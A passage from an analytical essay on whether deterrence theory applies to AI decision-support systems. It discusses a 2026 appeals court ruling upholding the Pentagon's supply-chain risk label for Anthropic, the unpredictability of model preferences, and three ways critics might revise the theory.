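An American court has treated the company's influence over its model as a security risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute over limits on military use of its model Claude. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court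 thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, and that the law did not require a finding of malice.

The ruling is contested. A California court had found a parallel designation unlawful in August, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, a request the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ruling is evidence of what a government fears about its supplier, not of what Claude would do in a war. But if the Pentagon is unsure whose preferences its own software reflects, a foreign government has even more reason to be unsure.

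An owner may also not know what its model prefers. At a hearing in the case, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even if a government stopped its supplier from changing a model after delivery, it might still not know how the model would rank outcomes in a crisis.

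Testing helps only in part. Jensen and colleagues could measure how much models' choices differed but could not explain why, because developers do not disclose their training data and procedures. A government that could measure its system's choices but not explain them might give a rival an honest but mistaken description of the system.

### Refuted, incomplete or confined to people

Critics could draw three different conclusions from all this, and each needs its own evidence.

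Refuting the theory for a particular system would require showing that its choices fit no stable ranking of outcomes, even after allowing for mistakes and chance. Fixed preferences can produce the pattern GPT-5.2 showed under deadlines, so that behaviour doesn't refute the theory. The changes with language come closer, but they aren't a general refutation because the same models were very consistent on some subjects, such as advising states not to build nuclear weapons. Researchers could test this by estimating a model's preferences from one set of crises and using them to predict its choices in another, with the wording changed. If the predictions were no better than guesses, a theory based on preferences would be of little use for that model.

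The evidence for the second conclusion, that the theory needs new inputs, is much stronger. Models differ from one another, and their advice changes with the state they serve. Analysts can still use the existing account of why threats work, but they have to measure things they used to assume, including how a system behaves under a deadline, how often its owner updates it and whether the owner's rival uses the same system. On this reading, Payne has found preferences that strategists had not measured, which is important but less than he claims.

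The third conclusion is that the theory applies only to the people in charge. This is clearly right for a machine with a fixed trigger, since no threat can change what it does. It is only partly right for a decision-support system. Only the official who approves the system's advice can fear punishment, but that advice may already have left out the option that a threat was meant to encourage. The more often people overrule such systems in a crisis, the more the official's preferences determine the outcome. The experiments on automation bias provide more direct evidence about this than any game between models.
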